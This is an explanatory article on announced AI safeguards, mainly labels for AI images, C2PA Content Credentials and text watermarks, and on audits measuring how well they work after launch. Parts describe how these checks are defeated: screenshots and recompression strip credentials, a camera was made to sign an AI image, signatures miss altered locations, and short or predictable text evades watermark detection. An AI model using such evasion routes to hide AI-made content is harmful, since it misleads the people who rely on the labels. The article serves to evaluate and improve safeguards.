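# Announced AI safeguards and their measured effectiveness after deployment

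## From announcement to effect: what it means for a safeguard to work

An AI safeguard is a measure that a company or government says will reduce a harm from artificial intelligence. It may be a technical feature, such as a watermark (a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or word choices of AI output, which a matching detector can find). It may also be a restriction built into a product, a usage policy that lists what customers may not do, or a law that requires people to disclose their use of AI. Companies and governments have announced many safeguards since chatbots and image generators reached the public in 2022. Independent researchers and journalists have tested far fewer of them after launch, and fewer still with a method that could detect a change in the harm itself.

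Labels on AI-made pictures illustrate the difficulty. In February 2024, Meta promised to label AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Axios' *Facebook, Instagram posts with AI-generated images will be labeled, Meta says* (2024), the company would use metadata, descriptive information stored in an image file, to recognise pictures from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. The software was not ready, and Meta told users to expect it in the "coming months". For files that carry no marker, Meta was also working on classifiers, programs designed to detect AI-made material from the content itself. Uploaders would have to declare realistic video and audio that was digitally made.

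In one sense, Meta kept this promise within four months, since labels began to appear in May 2024. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) gives figures for 1 to 29 October 2024. On Instagram alone, more than 330 million labelled items drew over a trillion label views, and users took more than 60 million actions on the labels, such as clicking to learn more. But without knowing how many AI-made items people posted in those four weeks, nobody can work out what share of them got a label. Meta also counts a view whenever the label appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it. Users took roughly six actions for every 100,000 views, which does not prove that they ignored the labels, since a person can read the words "AI info" without clicking on them.

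A seeded test, in which the auditor submits material of known origin and records what the system does with it, gets closer to an answer. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that a journalist ran such a test in early 2026 and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images. The meaning of that result depends on exactly what Meta promised. A Meta help page requires uploaders to label realistic video and audio but not images, so an AI image without readable metadata can go unlabelled even though its uploader has broken no rule. Even a well-run test of this kind measures only labelling, not whether fewer people were fooled.

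### Efficacy, compliance and effectiveness

People tend to use "working" for three different measurements. Efficacy is how well a safeguard performs in a controlled test. For example, a laboratory might add a watermark to a thousand images, crop and compress them, and count how many the detector still recognises. Compliance is whether the safeguard operates as announced once the public has the product, measured for example by the share of AI images that a platform labels. Effectiveness is how much the safeguard changes the outcome it is meant to change, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every statement about effectiveness contains an estimate.

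Most published numbers about AI safeguards are efficacy figures. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, reports one for prompt injection, which means feeding a model text crafted to get around its safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries at a newly released model succeeded about half the time, and the rate had been falling. This figure is useful for choosing between two defences, but it doesn't measure how many people attempt such attacks on real products, how often they stop at ten tries, or what damage follows when they succeed.

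There is also direct evidence that good test results do not carry over to use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evaluation gap". In one study they describe, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard benchmarks. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Both studies concern the quality of a model's answers rather than safeguards as such, but tests of safeguards have the same limitation, because they cover only the inputs their designers thought of.

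Compliance and effectiveness can diverge in either direction. A platform could label every AI image without changing anyone's mind, or label very few and still do a lot of good because those few include the fakes that millions of people see. A case from the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 shows how hard effectiveness is to measure. A Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta did not review it and later said that it required no AI label. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* describes how the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, overruled the company and told it to meet its public commitments. The Board called Meta's methods for labeling video, which depend on the uploader's honesty or on escalation to a specialist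 team, "neither robust nor comprehensive enough".

No one measured how many people a label would have kept from believing the video. Some viewers did not need one, since several commenters had already pointed out that the video was AI-generated, and others would have scrolled past a label without seeing it. The Board's judgement that the post created a material risk of misleading the public seems right, but it does not show how much a label would have reduced that risk.

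### The links between an announcement and a result

Between the press release and the reduced harm lies a chain of conditions, and a safeguard has to meet all of them. After the company has announced the measure, engineers have to build it; Meta's labelling software did not exist in finished form on the day of the promise. The company then has to switch it on across the whole product, including the video feed, the older app and the business tools. This is a common place for things to go wrong. The Oversight Board was concerned by reports that Meta was inconsistent in applying the C2PA standard even to the output of its own AI tools. (C2PA is the industry coalition that writes the standard for Content Credentials, signed metadata that records how a file was made and edited. The standard goes by the same name.)

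Next, the safeguard has to survive ordinary use. People screenshot, crop, compress and repost images, mostly without intending to hide anything, and Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that relatively simple processing can remove or degrade watermarks and provenance signals. If the signal survives and the platform turns it into a label, the viewer has to notice the label and respond differently, for example by doubting the picture, not sharing it or refusing to send money. Finally, the changed behaviour has to reduce the harm. A voter who learns that a picture is fake may already hold the belief it seemed to confirm, and a scammer whose fake photograph is labelled may switch to phone calls.

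The same chain fits other safeguards with small changes. For a rule against using a chatbot to write phishing emails, the customer who would have broken the rule has to notice and change course, and "surviving ordinary use" means still working when that customer rephrases the request.

Because each condition applies only to the cases that met the previous ones, the total effect is a product:

E = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

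E is the share of all cases in which the safeguard achieves its end, and each p is the share of cases that pass one link, among those that passed every earlier link. The formula follows from the rule that the chance of A and B together equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, so it is exact as long as each p is conditional on passing the earlier links.

A safeguard that depends on several steps can have a small overall effect even if no step has a very low success rate, because the rates multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of fakes come from tools that mark their output, 50% of marks lead to a label on the platform, viewers notice 60% of the labels, and 40% of the noticed labels change a belief. For simplicity, assume each fake has one viewer. Of 1,000 fakes, 700 carry a mark, 350 get a label, 210 have a label that the viewer notices, and 84 fail to deceive the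 viewer because of the label. The safeguard therefore counters 8.4% of fakes.

| Link | Invented share | Fakes left, of 1,000 | Total effect if this share rises by 10 points | Total effect if this link becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks the fake | 70% | 700 | 9.6% | 12.0% |
| The platform labels the marked file | 50% | 350 | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| The viewer notices the label | 60% | 210 | 9.8% | 14.0% |
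| The noticed label changes a belief | 40% | 84 | 10.5% | 21.0% |

The two columns on the right help in deciding which link to repair. One extra percentage point at any link adds E divided by that link's share, so a point gained at the weakest link adds the most. In the example, the weakest link is belief, where ten more points would lift the total from 8.4% to 10.5%. But some links are harder to improve than others. Whether a label persuades probably depends on its wording, how much the viewer trusts the platform and what the viewer already wanted to believe, and a software update can't settle those. Reading a mark that is already in the file is an engineering task under one company's control. If the platform raised its share from 50% to 100%, the total effect would double to 16.8%, which is likely the best repair available.

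If the platform labeled 100% of marked files, it would fully keep its promise, but 832 of the 1,000 fakes would still go uncountered. If every tool also marked its output, the share countered would rise to at most 24%, because the remaining losses depend on how viewers respond to the labels. The calculation leaves out the last link, from a changed belief to less harm, and including it could only lower the figure.

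### When the multiplication misleads

The shares that people put into the formula are often unreliable, usually because they were measured on one population and applied to another. For example, the 70% figure for fakes that carry a mark would in practice come from a survey of AI images in general, most of which are jokes, adverts and illustrations. If a sample of 1,000 AI images has 950 that are harmless and 50 that are meant to deceive, and 695 of the harmless images and 5 of the deceptive ones carry a mark, the overall rate is 70% but the rate among deceptive images is 10%. Using 10% in the formula, with the other shares unchanged, the safeguard counters 1.2% of deceptive images, one seventh of the first estimate.

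We have good reason to expect a skew in that direction, since people who set out to do harm can choose tools that leave no mark. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators, models whose files anyone can download and alter, have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Anyone who can alter a model this way can generally also run it without any marking its original developer intended.

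Figures from social media support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* looked for misinformation already in circulation and found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-generated items, most of the labelled ones on TikTok. In an earlier audit, journalists at Indicator posted harmless AI content of their own, and five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, about twice that rate. One would expect this gap if deceivers avoid or strip marks, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the two exercises covered different sets of platforms and different mixtures of image and video. The comparison does rule out treating the pass rate for an auditor's test images as the pass rate for propaganda.

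Similar errors can occur at later steps. An experiment that asks volunteers to look at a labelled picture may find that 40% of them change their minds, but people who notice a small label while scrolling are not a random sample of the public. They may be more suspicious and already doubt the picture, so the label would have less effect on their beliefs. Some fakes also reach far more people than others, so a percentage of fakes is not the same as a percentage of viewings, and an auditor has to specify which one a figure refers to. Finally, if viewers come to expect labels on AI content, they may mistake an unlabelled fake for a real photograph. The formula has no term for this harm, which has to be subtracted from the total.

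Developers often combine several safeguards, an approach they call defence in depth: a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring after release. Harm then occurs only if every layer fails, so if the layers fail independently, their failure rates can be multiplied. Two independent layers that each counter 8.4% of fakes would together counter about 16.1%, since 0.916 × 0.916 is roughly 0.839. But layers may not fail independently. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 update that sophisticated attacks built to break each layer can defeat several at once, and someone who chooses an unmarked image generator may well choose a platform with weak detection too. Layering helps, often considerably, but multiplying the failure rates of layers tested one at a time will overstate the benefit.

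### Policy without practice, and practice without result

Scholars of organisations were studying this kind of broken chain long before anyone labelled AI images. They call it decoupling, a loose or missing connection between what an organisation professes, what it does and what results. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, the familiar form, an organisation adopts a rule and does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows its rule faithfully, but the rule does not produce the result that justified it.

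Policy–practice decoupling is a break somewhere in the chain between the announcement and the working feature, and a compliance test can find it. Instagram's labelling of only 15 out of 105 images is an example, at least on the natural reading of Meta's promise. Means–ends decoupling is a break later in the chain, between the working feature and the harm. A compliance test can't detect this break because it checks only whether the feature works as promised. A platform that labelled all 105 images would pass even if no viewer learned anything from the labels.

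Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more prevalent and more consequential form. Outside pressure for accountability and transparency pushes organisations to bring practice into line with policy, but the connection between practice and purpose may remain unclear. They expect three consequences where organisations try to monitor such practices: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources shift away from core goals. Their argument rests on a review of research about organisations in general, so for AI companies it is only a hypothesis, though a plausible one. For example, a trust-and-safety department that cannot tell whether labels prevent deception can still count labels, report the count and redesign the label after each scandal.

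Some evidence suggests that the conditions for means–ends decoupling are present. The 2025 update from Bengio and colleagues describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which developers report how they manage risk. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. Researchers studying corporate social responsibility ran into the same problem earlier, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*, urges them to shift from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking how the programmes affect the environment and society.

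Getting platforms to label more AI content can make the labels less effective. Suppose a regulator fines platforms for every AI-marked file that appears without a label. Platforms would then have a strong incentive to label anything with a trace of AI in it, including holiday photographs with a lamp post edited out. Compliance would approach 100%, but viewers would see the label so often on harmless material that many would probably stop paying attention to it. The labels they did notice would also change their beliefs less often. Strict, uniform rules have the advantage of being the easiest to check, but the cases that matter most for deception usually vary.

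### The judgement of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest assessment of the evidence so far. Governments initiated it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and more than 100 experts contribute to it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI and deals more with safeguards inside models than with labels on social media, but it also discusses watermarks and metadata.

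In the update of November 2025, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain", and that experts disagree considerably about whether present approaches are appropriate or sufficient. They attribute the uncertainty partly to the speed at which developers build and release models, which makes it hard for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. The field also has few shared metrics for how safeguards perform in the real world over time, so it is hard to compare one company's figures with another's. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) adds that 12 leading developers have safety frameworks describing how they will handle severe risks, but that implementation can be mixed and outsiders find the commitments hard to verify. This leaves doubt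 about whether developers follow their frameworks, a question that comes before whether the frameworks work.

The full report of February 2026 repeats the judgement in more detail. Bengio and colleagues say a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across diverse real-world uses. They add that an effective technical safeguard does not ensure safety just by existing, because developers differ in whether and how they adopt it. High efficacy at one link of the chain therefore cannot make up for a low share at the next. They describe current efforts to prepare society to absorb harm from AI, such as media literacy programmes and tools for detecting AI-generated content, as "uneven and largely untested".

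None of this shows that safeguards fail. The same authors report that models have become harder to attack and that monitoring can prevent many potential harms, and both volumes treat layered defences as a clear improvement on single ones. Their evidence stops in December 2025, before the audits of 2026. The information they found missing was mostly from the later links of the chain, and they observe that better assessments would need greater access to data on how people use AI systems after release. The companies whose safeguards are in question hold much of that data.

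## Content Credentials: signed metadata from the generator to the feed

A platform that promises to label AI images from other companies' tools needs a way to recognise them. Several of the largest platforms have chosen Content Credentials, the signed metadata of the C2PA standard. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began work on the standard in 2021. The C2PA coalition now lists hundreds of members, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and the camera makers Sony and Nikon. Its members make tools for every stage from creating an image to displaying it, but a failure at one stage can undo the work done at the others.

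### From the generator to the editor

Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded street with ChatGPT, retouches it in Photoshop and posts it on LinkedIn. OpenAI's software first writes statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. One assertion records that a generative AI model made the picture. Another holds a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the bytes of the file. If anyone changes a single pixel, the same calculation gives a different hash, so the hash ties the assertions to this picture.

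In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the next step is to gather the assertions into a claim. The software signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, which the software embeds in the image file. The picture's hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest is part of the file and has to contain the hash. The software therefore leaves some bytes out of the calculation:

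h = H(all bytes of the file except those in the exclusion range)

H is the hash function, and h is the result stored in the manifest. A signer can also put other data in the exclusion range, such as where a photograph was taken, so that a user can delete it later without invalidating the signature.

The retouching in Photoshop changes the pixels, so the hash in OpenAI's manifest no longer matches. With Content Credentials switched on, Photoshop adds a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and a new signature, and keeps OpenAI's manifest in the file as a record of the original image. Anyone who opens the file can then trace its history from the retouching back to the AI model. An editing program that doesn't support the standard may save the picture without a manifest, or leave the old one attached to the new pixels, in which case any later check will report a mismatch.

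To check the file, LinkedIn or anyone else uses a program called a validator. It recalculates the hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the manifest, then does the same for each assertion. It tests the signature on the claim with the signer's public key, which matches the private key but is available to everyone. It also examines the signer's certificate, which ties the key to a named company, and checks whether it comes from a trusted issuer.

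If a forger changes "made by AI" to "taken with a camera", the assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger also updates the hash in the claim, the signature fails, and making a new signature requires a private key that validators accept.

### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the user knows who signed the manifest and that neither its statements nor the protected part of the file have changed since, but not whether the statements are true. For example, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, which gave the image the credentials of a real photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) found that months later one validator still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.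 C2PA makes the check for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

The same researchers gave a Pixel 10 Pro photograph a false location without breaking its signature, because the phone keeps GPS data in the exclusion range, which the signature doesn't cover. They also replaced timestamps without detection. Some credentials also expire. C2PA wrote in an earlier version of its specification that a camera's manifest would remain valid indefinitely, but an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026 but, by their account, none in the April 2026 version.

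These flaws matter most to someone who wants proof that a photograph is real. They matter less for AI labels, since OpenAI has no obvious reason to pass its pictures off as photographs, and a person who wants to hide a picture's origin doesn't need to forge credentials. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that taking a screenshot is enough to remove them.

A missing manifest proves very little about whether an image is AI-made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the images on a platform are AI-made and that 80% of those have credentials. If only 1% of real photographs have credentials, an image without them has about a 2% chance of being AI-made, because nearly all real photographs lack them too. If cameras signed 95% of real photographs,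 the chance would be about 31%, and a missing manifest would be a good reason for suspicion.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion without numbers. It argues that to deter people from removing metadata, platforms would have to treat its absence as suspicious, which is reasonable only if tools sign real content as well as synthetic content. Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its photos in October 2023, but the share of the world's photographs that are signed is still far below 95%.

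### What platforms do with the file

Social networks usually show people smaller, compressed copies of an uploaded picture, and making those copies often removes the metadata. The platform can still label the picture if it reads the manifest before making the copies and saves the result. But people who see a stripped copy can't inspect the credentials themselves, and if they download it and post it elsewhere, the file they upload won't have them either.

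The Washington Post tested this stage in October 2025. Its journalists generated one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

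One video can't show how often a platform labels AI material. It is better evidence of whether a platform strips the metadata, since a platform presumably processes most default uploads similarly. Not every platform had promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would do so using Content Credentials, but Meta and Pinterest had mentioned only images. Christa Muldoon, a Google spokesperson, replied that adoption would take time and that the work was ongoing.

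Eleven months later, platforms still commonly stripped the metadata. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted AI-made files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, downloaded the posts where they could, and found most of the original metadata gone. Hidden watermarks survived more often. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added new Content Credentials to the posts it had labelled, so that the next platform could read them.

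### Labelling rates from October 2025 to September 2026

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, has run two seeded tests on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In the three-week audit of October 2025, the platforms labelled 33% of the 516 posts. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of images. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. Yet 17 months earlier, MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024) had reported that TikTok was starting to read Content Credentials to label content from other companies' tools.

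Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results. They told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress and would improve, while Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. In its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that every platform except Instagram had raised its share of correct labels. Google was also adding C2PA metadata more consistently.

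Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a third test on 21 September 2026, with more generators but far fewer files. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files, because some tools offered only one of the two. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube as well, from empty accounts with standard settings. After 24 hours the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table's two right-hand columns divide these uploads by whether the original file had Content Credentials that a public validator could read.

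| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Files with Content Credentials | Files without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested | | |
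| Pinterest | 67% | not tested | | |

Together, the four platforms labelled 74% of the uploads with Content Credentials and 38% of those without. This suggests the standard helps, but the files also came from different generators, and one image or video from each is too small a sample to confirm it. X does not disclose how it detects AI content, but it probably reads Content Credentials, since it labelled only files that had them.

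Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large to be due to chance, but the two tests used different generators, so they can't show exactly how much the platform improved. TikTok's change is easier to interpret. In October 2025 it labelled no AI videos made outside its own tool, and in September 2026 it labelled five of the seven made with other companies' tools.

All of these auditors uploaded files directly from the generator, without trying to hide their origin. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined posts already on the same four platforms. They searched for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants", took a random sample of 400 posts, and judged that 43 were deepfakes, meaning AI-made or manipulated content that could pass for authentic. Of the 43, 14 (33%) had an AI label, compared with 61% in the upload test. The deepfakes in their wider sample, which included posts found through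 AI-related keywords, had a median of 160,000 views.

Deliberate removal of metadata by people trying to deceive is only one possible cause, as it is for the gap between Science Feedback's and Indicator's figures. Some of the circulating posts dated from before the platforms improved their labelling, and with only 43 posts, the true share could be well above or below a third. The researchers also probably missed the most convincing fakes, since five posts in which they could find no clear signs of AI had a label from the platform.

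### Where the labels go missing

Some files leave the generator without Content Credentials. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add them to images and videos from meta.ai, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Luma, a video and image generator, added no machine-readable metadata to either of the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested. OpenAI has closed one such gap. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added no Content Credentials, but the video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with OpenAI's developer tools in September 2026 had them.

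Other files have valid metadata in a format that the platform doesn't read. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body, traced many of the failures in Indicator's second audit to this cause. Meta AI recorded the AI origin of its images in a simple photo-metadata field that IPTC maintains. OpenAI and Google put the same vocabulary inside C2PA manifests, but used different versions of the C2PA specification. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the simple field, and Instagram seemed to do the opposite. Pinterest checked both, but could read OpenAI's manifests and not Google's, which were more complex.

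This means the 67% scores depend on which generators were tested. LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, which gives two thirds if the test files came from the three companies in about equal numbers. An audit that left Meta out would have given LinkedIn a perfect score. The same information explains much of Instagram's poor result. Meta had named Google and OpenAI in its February 2024 promise, but two years later Instagram apparently could not read the format that both companies used.

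IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata. This looks like an easy fix, because a platform that reads only one format could then recognise the file without changing its software. By September 2026 Instagram was labelling files that carried Content Credentials from six generators. It may have started to read C2PA manifests by then, or it may have detected the files some other way, since it also labelled an image from Luma that had no metadata.

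A platform that reads the metadata may still not show viewers a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Other platforms put the label where few people will look. Among 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. YouTube had made its labels more visible three months earlier. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, labels for realistic AI content now appear on top of short videos and directly below long ones, and only labels for unrealistic or slightly altered content remain in the description.

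Indicator found in March that the same kind of content could get a label or miss one depending on the device the auditor used to upload it. One likely reason is that some phones and apps compress a file before sending it, which removes the metadata before the platform's software can look for it. A company that tests its labels only by uploading original files from a desktop computer would miss this problem.

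Some failures remain hard to explain. TikTok reads Content Credentials, and in September it labelled files from Grok and Gemini but missed both of OpenAI's. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content in March, according to IPTC, but missed the one OpenAI video in September. Companies keep updating the generators and the platforms, so labelling that works in one audit may have broken by the next. After Indicator's first audit, Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, concluded that outsiders need to repeat these tests regularly and can't assume that a feature works because a company has launched it.

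### Real photographs with an AI label

In May 2024, Meta began labeling images with AI metadata "Made with AI", and photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on their real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the photography site PetaPixel, which found that using Photoshop's generative fill tool triggered the label even when the user had changed only a "tiny speck".

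The metadata was correct, because the photographer had used an AI tool. Meta wrongly treated any use of AI as a sign that AI had made the picture. In a case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the company acknowledged that the labels on lightly edited content had surprised many creators. It changed the wording to "AI info", which is meant to cover content made or edited with AI. The new label is accurate for more pictures but gives viewers less information, since it can appear on both an invented explosion and a portrait with one blemish removed.

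Neither the complaints nor the audits can be used to calculate a false-positive rate. Photographers reported the mistakes they noticed, and nobody took a sample of all photographs. Indicator's two tests and the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues used only AI-made material, so a platform that labeled every post as AI would have scored 100% in all three. To detect this, an auditor would also have to upload real photographs, including some with small AI edits.

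YouTube deals with the risk by trusting some kinds of evidence more than others. Since May 2026 it has automatically labelled videos in which its software detects significant realistic AI use, and creators who disagree can change the label. They can't remove it if C2PA metadata shows that the content is fully AI-generated, or if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools. This seems sensible, since signed metadata from a generator is much less likely than analysis of the pixels to misidentify a real photograph as AI-generated. But a creator who wants to deceive people can also remove a correct label if the file has no credentials.

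### Billions of labels

Platforms usually report how many labels they have applied. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) reports more than 1.3 billion labelled videos by November 2025, and C2PA (2026) reported over 3 billion pieces of content in July 2026. Meta counted more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook during 29 days of October 2024, not including those on Instagram. These counts show that the companies have deployed labelling at enormous scale, despite the failures found in the audits.

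Like Meta's count for Instagram, TikTok's label counts can't show what share of AI posts are labelled without a total for all AI posts. Three billion labels would cover 75% of AI-made items if TikTok's users had uploaded 4 billion by July 2026, but 10% if they had uploaded 30 billion. The label count also grows when people post more AI content, even if the platform recognises a smaller share of it than before, and when real photographs are labelled by mistake.

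TikTok's total also can't show how well Content Credentials work, because it combines labels from credentials, invisible watermarks and uploaders who declared their use of AI. In the dataset of Rijsbosch and colleagues, uploaders had applied 37% of the AI labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram. The European Union's public database of moderation decisions can't show this either, because it has no way to pick out decisions about labels.

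### Instagram's new penalty for unlabelled images

On 2 December 2026 Instagram announced a stricter labelling rule. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* reports that uploaders must now label any AI image that someone could reasonably mistake for a real photograph, as well as realistic video and audio. Minor edits such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction are exempt, which should spare many of the photographers who complained in 2024.

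Instagram stops recommending posts that break the rule, though the account's followers can still see them, and accounts that repeatedly break it can lose recommendations altogether. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* describes a similar penalty that Instagram had already introduced for profiles built around an AI-generated person. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company accepts it will make mistakes under the new rule and that creators can ask for a review.

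The penalty gives honest but careless users a good reason to label their pictures, especially since Instagram says that a label does not reduce a post's reach. Its effect on people who intend to deceive is more doubtful. Meta says that its detection depends on C2PA and IPTC metadata and that it cannot label every AI-generated image. If so, Instagram can mainly punish unlabelled posts whose files still have this metadata, and it could have labelled those posts itself. Someone who posts a screenshot of a fake instead of the original file would avoid both the label and the penalty.

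Instagram has also started to label some real photographs and videos "camera capture", which addresses the harder problem of giving genuine pictures a mark that viewers could learn to expect. For now the label covers only pictures taken with Instagram's own camera, so nearly all real photographs will still lack it. Instagram tells users that a post without the label is not necessarily AI.

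## Watermarks and the detectors meant to find them

A watermark is part of the picture itself, or of the wording of a text, so it can survive copying that strips Content Credentials from a file. Anyone can read Content Credentials with free software, but most watermark detectors need a secret key that the provider holds. The public therefore depends on the provider both to mark the content and to let somebody check for the mark.

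### How a secret key leaves a pattern in text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could sensibly continue with either "overcast" or "grey". Readers rarely care which. A long text contains many such choices, and a watermark uses them to leave a pattern.

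SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, replaces the ordinary random draw of the next token with a knockout tournament. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how it works. The software first draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. It then uses the secret key and the tokens just before this position to calculate a score for each candidate, called a g-value. In the simplest version, a g-value is either 0 or 1, and the scores look like coin flips to anyone without the key. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances. Eight candidates need three rounds, each with new g-values, and the winner becomes the next token.

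The tournament favours high-scoring words, but a word's score depends on the text before it. "Grey" may score 1 after one phrase and 0 after another, so over many sentences the model uses it about as often as it would without the watermark. In the non-distortionary setting, the watermark doesn't change how likely the model is to give any particular response, but repeated answers to the same question become more alike if the key stays the same. A stronger setting, called distortionary, makes the watermark easier to detect but alters the model's probabilities.

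To check a text, a detector with the same key recalculates the g-values of all its tokens and averages them. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains this as a statistical test. In text that a person wrote, each g-value is 1 about half the time, so the average should be close to ½. It will rarely be exactly ½, just as 100 coin flips rarely give exactly 50 heads. The typical deviation is:

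s = √(1/(4mn))

Here n is the number of tokens and m the number of tournament rounds. The formula comes from the fact that a fair coin scored 0 or 1 has a variance of ¼, and averaging mn independent coins divides the variance by mn. The detector then works out how many typical deviations the text's average, ḡ, lies above ½:

z = (ḡ − ½) / s

The detector flags the text if z is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of about 2.33, it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

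### Why short and predictable texts escape

A tournament with one round and two candidates shows where the signal comes from. If both candidates are the same word, the key makes no difference, and the winner's score averages ½. If they are different words, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so its score averages ¾. If d is the chance that the two candidates differ, the overall average is:

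½ × (1 − d) + ¾ × d = ½ + d/4

If "overcast" and "grey" each had a 50% chance of coming next, the candidates would differ half the time and the average would be 0.625. After "2 + 2 =", nearly every candidate is "4", so the average stays very close to 0.5 and provides almost no evidence for the detector to use.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text because the typical deviation shrinks as the text grows, while the amount the watermark adds above ½ stays the same. The table uses invented values for d of 20% for ordinary prose and 4% for very predictable text such as code. It assumes a single round and a 1% false-positive rate.

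| Length in tokens | Average score needed for a flag | Prose detected (average score 0.55) | Predictable text detected (average score 0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.616 | 9% | 2% |
| 400 | 0.558 | 37% | 3% |
| 900 | 0.539 | 75% | 4% |

The detector finds most of the prose once the text reaches 900 tokens, but hardly any of the predictable text at any length in the table. More rounds would provide more evidence per token and raise all these rates, but they can't produce a signal where the model has only one plausible next word.

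### Watermarks in pictures

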